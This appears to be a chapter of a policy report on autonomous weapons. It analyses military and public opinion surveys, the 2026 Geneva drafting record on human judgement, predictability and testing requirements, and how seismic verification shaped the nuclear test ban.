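Officers' attitudes give some indication of how armed forces would use autonomous weapons. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the United States draws its future generals and admirals. He used a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can measure how much each feature affects their judgments.

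The officers were more sceptical than American military planners tend to assume. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that they questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Oversight is relevant to the Geneva talks because some governments fear that new rules would make their weapons less useful. If oversight makes officers trust a weapon more, rules could make them more willing to use it, which most campaigners do not want from a treaty.

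*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examines the officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions, which are made far from the battlefield. But Lushenko's most important finding for predicting use may be that officers can approve systems they do not trust, which he called "a serious problem" in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), published a month after the survey. An officer might approve such a system under orders, or because the alternative is worse. A government therefore cannot count on its officers' doubts to keep an unreliable weapon out of use. Surveys also cannot establish whether sceptical officers check a machine's output more carefully; only behavioural experiments can test that.

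In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, Carpenter (2013) found stronger opposition to these weapons among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, with the strongest among active-duty troops. But only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a sample of that size would normally include about five active-duty troops.

### The polls behind the campaign for a treaty

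Campaigners paid for the best-known international polls. The polling company Ipsos surveyed adults in 26 countries in December 2018 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (Ipsos, 2019), 61% opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 56% in a similar poll in January 2017, and 22% supported them. Two years later, Ipsos surveyed 20,505 adults in 28 countries, and *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) reports 61% opposed and 21% in support.

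The campaign timed and presented such figures to influence the talks. In November 2019, on the first day of a CCW meeting, Human Rights Watch (2019) released a YouGov poll in which almost three-quarters of respondents in ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a treaty. None of the ten governments was doing so at the time. Two of them, Belgium and Ireland, were among the leaders of the push for a treaty in 2026, but so much else had changed by then that little of this can be credited to the poll. After the 28-country poll, Human Rights Watch (2021) announced that 75% of people "with a firm opinion" were opposed, a figure that left out everyone who was unsure. Amnesty International said that states blocking a ban were "totally out of step with public opinion", according to Common Dreams' *Call for Global Ban as Poll Shows Overwhelming Public Opposition* (2019).

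Amnesty's complaint applies well to some countries. Opposition in the 2018 poll was highest in Türkiye, at 78%, yet the Turkish government rejects a binding instrument and a state-owned company there makes the Kargu-2. Support was highest in India, at 50%, and Israel, at 41%. But the arguments that Russia, Türkiye and the United States make in Geneva are mostly about existing law, so poll results do not refute them.

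The averages also need to be read with care. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which reports a newer poll for the organisation Lex International, explains that the global average is not weighted by population, so Hungary counts as much as India. In nine countries, including China, India and Türkiye, the samples were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. The earlier polls probably have similar limits, since Human Rights Watch described the 2020 samples as representative in only 18 of the 28 countries.

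A general survey question about autonomous weapons doesn't measure how much human control people would require. Someone who opposes a machine that picks its own targets might still accept a loitering munition if a soldier had limited its search to ten minutes over an empty field.

### An argument about the public conscience

Opinion polls bear on the law of war because the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions, directs states to consider the "dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers a practice. Human Rights Watch relied on the clause in an early report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested that argument with a survey in 2013. She wrote on openDemocracy that 55% of Americans in the survey opposed the weapons and 53% supported the campaign to ban them.

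In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) repeated a version of her question and added an experiment. Among American respondents given no context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Opposition was weaker among respondents asked to assume that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual, as with nuclear weapons", and that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

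Carpenter replied on the academic blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that leading questions can produce almost any answer. Horowitz had given people only reasons to support the weapons and had not asked anyone to imagine the weapons malfunctioning or killing civilians. She also argued that conscience is a moral limit on self-interest, and that people may still have that limit even if they relax their objections to save their own side's soldiers. In her own survey, she had asked people to explain their answers. She reported in Good Authority that supporters mostly wanted to protect "our troops" and hardly ever gave humanitarian reasons.

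Carpenter was right that Horowitz's experiment was one-sided, and her unprompted question better measures what people think before anyone tries to persuade them. But a government at war would try to persuade them, with much the same arguments that Horowitz used, so his experiment is the better guide to how long public opposition might last.

A later experiment addresses part of Carpenter's objection. Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann gave people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China information about the risk that a weapon would misidentify its target. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, reports that this information had similar effects in all four countries, and that whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.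 If opinion depends on the risk of mistakes, people need realistic error rates to form a settled view, and armies seldom publish them.

Other objections may not depend on error rates. Horowitz and Maxey argue in *Morally opposed?* (2026) that the stability of people's attitudes depends on moral conviction and on whether they are concerned about the weapons themselves or the results. According to Amnesty International USA, two-thirds of opponents in the 2018 Ipsos poll were most concerned that the weapons would "cross a moral line". Some of them would presumably object even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

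### Polls from 2025 and 2026

Answers in more recent American polls depend heavily on the wording. A Gallup poll in September 2025 found 48% against developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% in favour, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Horowitz's result nine years earlier was almost the same, although the questions differed. Opinion changed when Gallup asked people to suppose that another country was building such weapons.

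Several more polls followed in early 2026, during the US government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its AI. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) covers 1,976 adults, polled on 25 February for a Washington think tank. In early March the company polled 2,200 adults for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the exact wording of the questions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 adults later that month.

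| Poll | Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | A human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% agree |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" | 75% agree, 11% disagree |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide to take a life without a human making the final decision | 29% agree, 57% disagree |
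| Quinnipiac University | The military using AI to select targets | 36% support, 51% oppose |

The questions in the top and third rows cover nearly the same issue but are worded in opposite ways, and 79% backed a final human decision in one poll but only 57% in the other. The war with Iran began between the two polls and may have changed some minds. A likelier explanation is that people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, and in the March poll they had to disagree to favour human control.

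The two March questions are easier to compare because the same people answered both at the same time. At least 4% of them must have agreed with both statements, since 75% and 29% add up to 104%. Their answers are consistent if they thought that a commander who limits a weapon before launch has exercised meaningful judgement and need not approve each strike, as several governments argue in Geneva. Campaigners for human control could cite the 75%, but so could the United States, which had just proposed "good faith human judgement and care" to the Geneva group.

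Framing does not always change the result. In the February poll, 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, and another 49% wanted it to research them but not deploy them. When a separate question mentioned defending against enemies who might use such weapons, 71% supported research and development, close to the combined 70% from the first question.

The public appears much more permissive in the best recent international survey than in the Ipsos polls. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only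 in the United Kingdom (3.89).

Support was probably higher because the survey described an AI-controlled "defense system" that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that an offensive weapon would probably have met more principled opposition. The wording also implies that the system hits the right targets, but whether it would do so is the main point in dispute. An average above 4 does not mean that most people approve, so the survey does not directly contradict Ipsos's finding that 61% were opposed. The survey also left out India, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Türkiye.

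Jungherr and colleagues also asked people whether machines should ever decide about life and death, and how much AI benefits society in general. People's views on the benefits of AI predicted their rating of the autonomous weapon about four times as strongly as their moral objections did. A survey taken at one time cannot show that one attitude causes the other. But if views on AI's benefits do shape opinion about weapons, that opinion may depend more on people's experience of AI at work and at home than on anything diplomats do. In the United States that experience seems to be getting worse. Quinnipiac University found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier.

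## The drafting record: which technical requirements survived in 2026

Between December 2025 and November 2026, governments had to decide which technical requirements for autonomous weapons they could all accept. They started from a rolling text dated 18 December. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, turned it into a draft report in July, which he revised until the group adopted a final version in September. In November the review conference agreed on a new mandate. By then governments still agreed that people must exercise judgement over these weapons, but they had dropped the wording that came closest to something a tester could measure.

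### What the December text required

The group had provisionally reached consensus on the December text. It made lawful use depend on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the GGE on LAWS listed measures by which states should provide it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations;
- effects that users can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements;
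- mission settings that the system cannot change significantly without a human;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

The loitering munition on its half-hour search could meet most of these requirements, but it is harder to say whether the soldier can anticipate its effects.

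The July 2024 version of the text included the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". The December 2025 version omitted them and had only a more general provision, under which states should ensure, through testing and training, that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The four terms returned in the July 2026 draft, in a provision that applied them all to a weapon's operation. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes this provision and urges governments to keep it.

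The four terms that governments deleted in September had returned to the text only two months earlier. By contrast, the group had provisionally accepted the reference to ethical considerations in December.

The July draft also dropped the restriction limiting autonomous weapons to targets that the ICRC calls military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their use. A civilian bus, for example, is a military objective only while it carries troops. Software that recognises objects by their appearance has a reasonable chance of identifying a tank correctly, but a bus looks the same whether or not it is carrying troops. The ICRC asked governments to restore the restriction.

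Human Rights Watch and the Washington Post each listed deletions from the adopted report. In the last column below, "not listed" means that neither list includes the provision, although delegates may still have changed its wording.

| Requirement | December 2025 | Drafts from July to 3 September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Becomes "control and human judgement" | Kept in the new form |
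| Limits on area, duration and targets | All three, plus the number of engagements; military objects only | Restriction to military objects and number of engagements dropped | Not listed |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Kept among the control measures | Not listed |
| Realistic testing | Testing, including "realistic simulations" | "Realistic" dropped; several delegations want it back | Not listed |
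| Predictability and reliability | Absent | Present, with a dispute over "adequately" | Cut |
| Explainability and traceability | Absent | Both present in July; explainability gone by 3 September | Cut |
| Automation bias | States should prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible" | Dispute over the qualifier | Not listed |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Still present | Cut |
| Legal review after modification | If the change has a "significant impact" | United States and Russia oppose it | Not listed |
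| Incident investigation | Mechanisms for investigation, reporting and appropriate action | Those words removed | Not listed |

### Control that need not be human

For the last session, the chair changed the main phrase from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change. According to the United Nations transcript, it had objected to the old phrase because some readers could think it required a human to keep controlling the system while it operates. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one. The United Kingdom supported the change, adding that human mechanisms are "only one facet of the broader set of controls" that lawful use may require.

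The British argument fits the way armed forces work. For example, a geofence that stops a munition at the edge of a village is a control that works without anyone watching. But the new word order also allows a government to argue that only the judgement has to be human. The representative of the University of Nottingham noticed that two paragraphs no longer had "human" before "control" and asked the group to restore it. The change does less harm if the report also makes clear that people exercise the control, which is how Greece and Stop Killer Robots read the drafts.

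Delegates also disagreed about how long a person must be able to act on a judgement. One proposed edit would have required users to keep that ability throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats can arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The record of the Patriot missile system supports Singapore, since its crews had at best a minute or so. But a munition that searches farmland for half an hour leaves more time to intervene, and an exception for defence against incoming missiles would have met the objection while keeping the requirement for all other systems.

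The ICRC took a middle position. It said that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, only over its effects in a particular attack. It also pointed out that the control measures were minimal. They set no maximum area or duration, and two of them required only that users be able to do something, not that they do it. The ICRC therefore thought that governments could not weaken the measures further without making them meaningless.

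Several governments wanted that flexibility. Canada said that the measures were not existing obligations and were not cumulative, so a state could choose among them according to the circumstances. But Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options, and Stop Killer Robots later used the phrase "optional menu". When the chair added "as feasible" to the paragraph on exercising judgement, Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference".

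Even the strictest version would have set no maximum for the most important quantity, the size of the search area. In the worked example, enlarging the area from 2.5 to 100 square kilometres raised the chance of a wrong choice from 5% to 87%, yet an army could have complied with a duty to limit the area by setting either size as its limit. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements, but that would only have reduced the damage after a first mistake.

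### Testing under what conditions?

By 2 September the chair's text called for testing within "simulations" but no longer included the word "realistic". Australia and Mexico wanted the word restored. The United Kingdom preferred to require simulations only "when necessary", on the reasonable ground that an army may be able to establish a weapon's performance in other ways, such as range trials.

Ukraine supported strict testing, even though it is at war, relies heavily on drones, and might have been expected to resist anything that slows a new weapon down. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the group that simulations "must reproduce the actual circumstances of use". Ukraine also wanted to keep the criteria of predictability and reliability. The delegate called the reliability requirement "ordinary common sense" because anyone responsible for using such a weapon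 would want it to be reliable.

Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security were concerned about the loss of the word "variable", which an earlier draft had used to describe test environments. They warned that without it, a state could test a weapon in a narrow range of conditions that did not match its use. They suggested "representative and anticipated" environments instead. Their concern is statistically sound, because trials in dry weather put no limit on a weapon's error rate in snow. The word "realistic" does not solve this problem, because a realistic simulation could still cover only dry fields.

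Russia found the chair's wording too complicated and on 3 September proposed a shorter version, under which states would have assessed a weapon's performance "within realistic simulations in the expected operational environments". On this point, Russia's proposal was closer than the chair's text to what Australia and Ukraine wanted. But it called only for an assessment, so a weapon that performed badly would still have met the requirement.

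The chair also made a less noticed change. The draft had required states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, while his revision required only that these *can be understood*. He explained that understanding is "difficult to ensure", according to the United Nations transcript of that morning. The philosophers' tracing condition would also allow this wording, but most participants in the first TNO triage experiment left the explanations unread, which is a reason to want a stronger requirement.

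### How predictable is "adequately predictable"?

The most heated argument about a technical standard concerned one subparagraph on predictability, reliability and traceability. France proposed qualifying the terms with "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Australia, Singapore and Japan supported this. Australia explained that the qualifier was meant to ensure a weapon is predictable enough to inform its users' judgement. Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard the text set.

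Türkiye wanted a qualifier for another reason. It said that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and that readers could think the draft demanded a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system. This is correct, but Pakistan answered that no one was asking for absolute predictability. Switzerland asked how an army could comply with humanitarian law, for instance when estimating harm to civilians, without predicting a weapon's effects. Switzerland's argument seems stronger, because a commander who cannot estimate the harm cannot weigh it against the military advantage.

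The United States preferred to delete the subparagraph but said it was willing to work on the concepts if the group had more time. Israel agreed, and objected that it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to humanitarian law. Some delegations had raised a similar objection about humanitarian law in March, arguing that disputed terms were not part of the existing law, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation behind Reaching Critical Will. Pakistan had replied that safeguards should be judged by whether they meet the challenges of this century, not by whether an older treaty contains the word.

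On the afternoon of 3 September, the University of Nottingham addressed the complaint about clarity by offering definitions of reliability and predictability. Reliability would refer to the probability that a weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects. Predictability would refer to anticipating its behaviour "under foreseeable conditions of use". Both definitions are close to how engineers use the words, and both describe something testers can measure. Nottingham did not propose a minimum probability, so the definitions would have established what to test but not which weapons pass.

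"Adequately" has the same gap. One government could call a munition with a known 18% chance of a wrong choice adequately predictable because the army knows the figure, and another could say that no adequate standard allows such a high chance of error. A vague duty would probably still have been better than none, because a government that had to show adequate predictability would have needed an estimate, and other governments could have asked how it had arrived at one.

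Ten delegations spoke about the subparagraph that afternoon. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru wanted to keep it in some form, Türkiye wanted to qualify it, and the United States and Israel wanted to delete it. None cited a trial, an error rate or an experiment. With six more speakers waiting, the chair asked whether anyone had "a magic solution", assumed nobody did, and moved on.

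### Updates, incidents and the verbs

In the invented case of the munition that struck a tractor, a software update two days earlier had contributed to the mistake. The December text contained a safeguard against such cases, under which states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. On 3 September the United States told the group that it could not accept this provision, and Russia called it redundant and asked the chair to delete it.

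Russia's objection would be right if the ordinary duty to review new weapons already covered every important update. Ukraine argued that it does not, because one provision concerns new weapons and the other concerns changes to weapons an army already has. The United Kingdom supported a review but objected that the draft would have lawyers check whether the modification complies with the law, rather than whether the modified weapon can still comply. The difference matters because retraining a neural network can have side effects. Brazil reminded the Americans of a possible compromise they had suggested earlier, under which changes to the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully operate would call for a review.

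Türkiye had a separate objection to the paragraph on legal reviews. It has not joined the First Additional Protocol and did not want to accept wording taken from it. The day before, Ukraine had answered a similar argument by observing that some countries outside the protocol review their weapons effectively, while some parties to it have no review procedure.

The provision on investigating incidents lost much of its content before the final night. In December it had called for "effective internal mechanisms" for investigation, reporting and appropriate action when the use of an autonomous weapon may have violated humanitarian law. The chair removed those three tasks in his September revision, saying that the paragraph now kept the essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The British delegate pointed out that the sentence no longer included the mechanisms' purpose. Under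 this wording, a state could have claimed to comply by having an office that received incident reports and filed them.

Delegates then argued about the verb in the same sentence, which was "must" in the draft. The United States wanted "need to", because it reserved "must" for existing legal duties, and the United Kingdom and South Korea agreed. Russia wanted "are encouraged to". Panama insisted on "must". When the chair was ready to propose the American wording, Russia would not accept it. Ireland and Switzerland resisted a similar Russian proposal in the paragraph on training and interfaces, where the existing verb was "should", which Ireland said was already quite weak.

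On automation bias, by contrast, an argument over qualifiers made the draft slightly stronger. Under the chair's version, states should prevent and mitigate the bias "as feasible". Britain, Switzerland and Belgium preferred the older "as much as possible", while Norway did not see what the new words added, since "should" did not oblige anyone to do the impossible. The United States suggested having no qualifier, Britain agreed, and the chair removed "as feasible". Ukraine had wanted to make the duty firm, arguing that reducing bias is part of the precautions an attacker must take. None of the versions included a way to tell whether a measure had worked, so an army could satisfy them with an hour's lecture on the dangers of over-trusting machines.

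### The last night

On Friday, 4 September, the chair held a short open session to put some understandings on record before the parties finished the text in private. The most technical was that the report covers any system that *is capable of* identifying, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, whatever its designers intended. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to escape the rules by describing an autonomous munition as a remotely controlled one with an extra mode.

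The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a "specific group" that the people planning the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. A munition that a soldier sends to search for armoured vehicles is still an autonomous weapon if its software selects which one to hit. It may fall outside the description if officers have identified a particular column of tanks and the munition attacks that column. A tester could not distinguish these cases by examining the software alone, because the same munition might be used in both ways.

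Türkiye then stated its conditions for joining consensus. It said that "control and human judgement" creates no standard beyond existing law, and that every "must" applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. It also said that the text did not require constant direct control over a weapon, and that the text allowed autonomous functions within mission settings that a human had authorised. Other governments did not have to share these readings, but Turkish officials can now cite them if anyone invokes the report.

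The United Nations transcript ends with the chair proposing to "stop the clock" and asking the parties to meet again in Room 3 at half past seven. Diplomats stop the clock to finish work after a deadline without officially missing it. This is why in den Bosch dates the adoption of the report to 4 September and Human Rights Watch dates the end of the meeting to the early hours of 5 September.

Three weeks later, the Washington Post described what had happened behind closed doors. It relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). According to a summary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), American and Russian diplomats made extensive changes to the text while the UN's cameras were off and observers were out of the room. Each country brought about ten lawyers,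 nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations. The changes came so quickly that smaller delegations could not keep up.

The Post reported the deletion of three safeguards. One required weapons to operate predictably and reliably, and another required users to consider ethics. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes the third as "a requirement for humans to review targets selected by artificial intelligence".

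### Checking the accounts against each other

The sources for this story are anonymous, but its main claim has good support. On the day itself, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that the two countries' opposition was putting an agreement in doubt. Two diplomatic sources told Le Poidevin that both countries had proposed late changes and deletions. A week later, Austria complained openly of "fundamental changes" that "a few delegations" had introduced at the last minute, without naming the delegations. The number of lawyers and the confusion among smaller delegations come only from the Post's reporting.

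Human Rights Watch confirms the first two deletions. It lists predictability, reliability and the reference to ethics as removed, and also blames Russia and the United States. It does not mention a requirement to review targets, and it counts the affirmation of human control and judgement among the report's strengths.

The closest provision in the December text had a human assess the *legal obligations*, particularly those concerning the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A commander could have made that assessment before launch without seeing the vehicle that the munition later selected. A duty to review every target before a strike would have been far stricter. It would have ruled out the way autonomous weapons by definition operate, and most governments had never agreed to that. So the Post's third item probably refers to a more modest safeguard than many readers would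 assume. Its loss still matters because the legal assessment was the only measure that clearly required a person to think about a particular use of the weapon.

The Post's emphasis on the last day also somewhat overstates the two countries' role in weakening the text. The chair had already removed explainability in the revised draft he circulated on the morning of 3 September, and Chile, Pakistan, Austria and others said they regretted it. The same revision dropped a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist. He was trying to save the rest of the text, and several governments that disliked the deletion told him they understood it. Norway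 called what remained a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would struggle with anything weaker.

In den Bosch gave a much more favourable account when he presented the report to the conference's preparatory committee. According to the United Nations transcript, he called it "a monumental result" and told delegates that their concessions were "not a loss". He listed a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement with supporting measures, steps to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. None of these contradicts Human Rights Watch's list of deletions. He did not mention predictability, reliability, ethics or traceability.

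Those who wanted the deleted terms can take some comfort from how he described the measures to reduce risk. He said they rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances. Utrecht University had argued during the session that anticipating effects is essentially what predictability means, and this seems broadly right. Reliability is harder to read into the phrase, because an army may understand an unreliable munition well, knowing, for example, that it hits the wrong vehicle one time in ten.

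The two accounts also differ on the report's legal scope. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version narrowed the scope from all of international law to humanitarian law alone. The chair spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is wider because, as Panama had pointed out earlier in the week, humanitarian law is not the only branch that applies in war. If the chair was quoting the report, a lawyer could still use the report to argue from human rights law, though less easily than before.

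He also said that he had tried to run the process in "a transparent and inclusive manner". That fairly describes much of the three years, when he issued repeated drafts and let observers speak in formal sessions, but not the final evening, when observers were excluded. Excluding them was normal for informal consultations between the parties, but this time the parties were changing a text that outsiders had spent years commenting on, and no public transcript records who asked for each change.

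According to ifeng's summary of the Post, the US defence department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contained several requirements similar to those the diplomats struck out. In June, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, but it had not published a new version by late September. The department was therefore revising a policy with similar requirements while American diplomats were removing predictability and reliability from the UN report.

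### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The group's report recommended that the review conference endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the group would continue its work. Neither recommendation mentioned a treaty. The report left the most important decision to the conference, where any party could block it.

Support for negotiations had grown in the meantime. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties to the convention ready to negotiate before the last session, and Human Rights Watch reported 70 after it. Some of them had evidently decided that even a weaker text was worth negotiating on. The ICRC wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle any issue the group had failed to settle in its last week.

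At the conference, the seven countries that led the push for a treaty proposed negotiating one within a year. Talks on the proposal continued through the last night and collapsed just before five in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, after Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The conference instead asked the parties "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Talks on this instrument will run until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Ziegler (2026) describes the outcome as "minimal consensus" in the title of *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

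News reports disagree slightly about who was responsible for blocking the negotiations. Stanciuc and the Guardian blame Russia, while JURIST attributes the outcome to both Russia and the United States. The difference may only be one of emphasis, since a government has less need to refuse openly when another that shares its view has already done so.

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can produce a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly created a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted one. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the new one leaves open whether the result will be binding. The new mandate is still a small advance on the 2023 one, which asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument". Delegates now have to produce the instrument itself, so a government that wants to avoid any rules will find it harder to argue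 that the text is merely a list of ideas.

If the seven countries had succeeded, the parties would have finished a treaty by about the end of 2027. Instead, the group's meetings that year will fall in the middle of its mandate, when governments usually have little reason to make concessions. The mandate did not restore any of the technical requirements the group cut in September, so delegates who want them will have to propose them again.

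Ireland said in September that it regarded the set of elements as non-exhaustive and expected deleted concepts to return at a later stage. Germany said it still considers rules on manufacturing, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer an integral part of any future negotiation, and Chile described the text as a starting point. A delegation that reintroduces reliability in 2027 could propose Nottingham's definition and cite trial results that show what a given standard would require of a real weapon. However, the United States, Russia or Israel could refuse again under the consensus rule, regardless of the trial results.

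## Earlier treaties where technical evidence changed the outcome

Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, nuclear test explosions in 1996 and anti-personnel mines in 1997. Each agreement followed years of work by specialists, with eye doctors studying lasers, seismologists studying nuclear tests and war surgeons studying mines. Military secrecy and consensus rules hindered these efforts too, so the three cases give some idea of when evidence can change what governments agree to. The test ban has the longest scientific record.

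### Listening for underground explosions

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away. *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, 1987) divides the problem into detecting an event, locating it and identifying it as an explosion or an earthquake. Identification is the hardest. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slip past each other, which produces much stronger surface waves relative to the waves that travel through the deep earth. Seismologists can compare the two kinds of wave to identify an event, but in small events both may disappear into the background noise.

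At first, much of the evidence came from governments with a stake in what it showed. In 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first fully contained underground test. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made and tested American nuclear weapons, announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 kilometres away. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian seismologist who took part in the later work, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested.

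In Geneva in 1958, experts from East and West discussed a network of about 170 stations to detect nuclear tests. It would have distinguished 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion from explosions, and inspectors would have checked the rest on site. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year, and the Americans about 100. Governments were still arguing over the number of inspections in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

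### Twenty years of joint trials

After another meeting of experts in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and in July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference, which is separate from the CCW, set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members, mostly seismologists, came from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and neutral countries.

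The group met for four weeks a year and had two chairmen in two decades. The second, Dahlman, describes its work in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013). By 1978 the group had a basic design with more than 50 seismic stations around the world, a system for exchanging their data, and international centres to process the data. The centres would locate events, but each government would decide for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. This made the plan easier to accept because no government had to trust a rival's verdict.

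The group then tested the design in three large trials, mostly using natural earthquakes, which provided plenty of data without the need for test explosions.

| Trial | Stations and countries | Data centres | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Washington, Moscow, Stockholm | Regular exchange of brief measurements over the world weather service's network |
| 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | The same three and Canberra | Exchange of the recorded waves themselves |
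| 1995–2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations, with 60 countries taking part | Washington only | Continuous operation |

In 1984 the participants showed that they could exchange seismic data across the Cold War divide. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Campanella and colleagues, 1986) reports mostly mundane problems at the Washington centre, such as duplicate messages and messages in the wrong format. But one good station is not enough to locate an event, because analysts calculate a location from the times at which waves arrive at different stations, and they need at least four. The centre could locate only 586 of the 1,347 events reported by the station at Fairbanks, Alaska.

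The 1991 trial exposed more serious weaknesses. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) says that analysts could not match more than half of the reported signals to any event. All four centres had found only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins. Roughly half of the stations were in or around Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, while Africa and South America had few stations. The experts also acknowledged that, 15 years after the group began, they had not yet addressed how to tell explosions from earthquakes. They published these results, which a government presenting its own trial might have left out, and changed the design. They replaced the four centres with one and added a second tier of stations that would send data on request.

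The third trial came closest to measuring what a treaty would need. *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), from the Norwegian seismic observatory NORSAR, reports that the network performed as well as theory had predicted, at the 90% level, in regions with enough stations. Coverage was still uneven, so estimates for other regions relied on models. The network also needed more calibration before it could locate events within an area of 1,000 square kilometres, equal to a circle about 18 kilometres in radius. Frode Ringdal, who wrote the paper, was the group's scientific secretary and had an interest in its success, but he listed these gaps plainly.

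### How small a test must the network catch?

Seismologists could quantify the proposed network's detection limits. According to Ringdal, a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock corresponds roughly to magnitude 4, which the network could detect with 90% confidence in much of the northern hemisphere. The same explosion in dry, loose ground might register between 3 and 3.5. In a large underground cavity, which muffles the waves, it could fall well below 3. Waves are ten times smaller for each one-point drop in magnitude, so a country that tested secretly in a suitable cavity might avoid detection.

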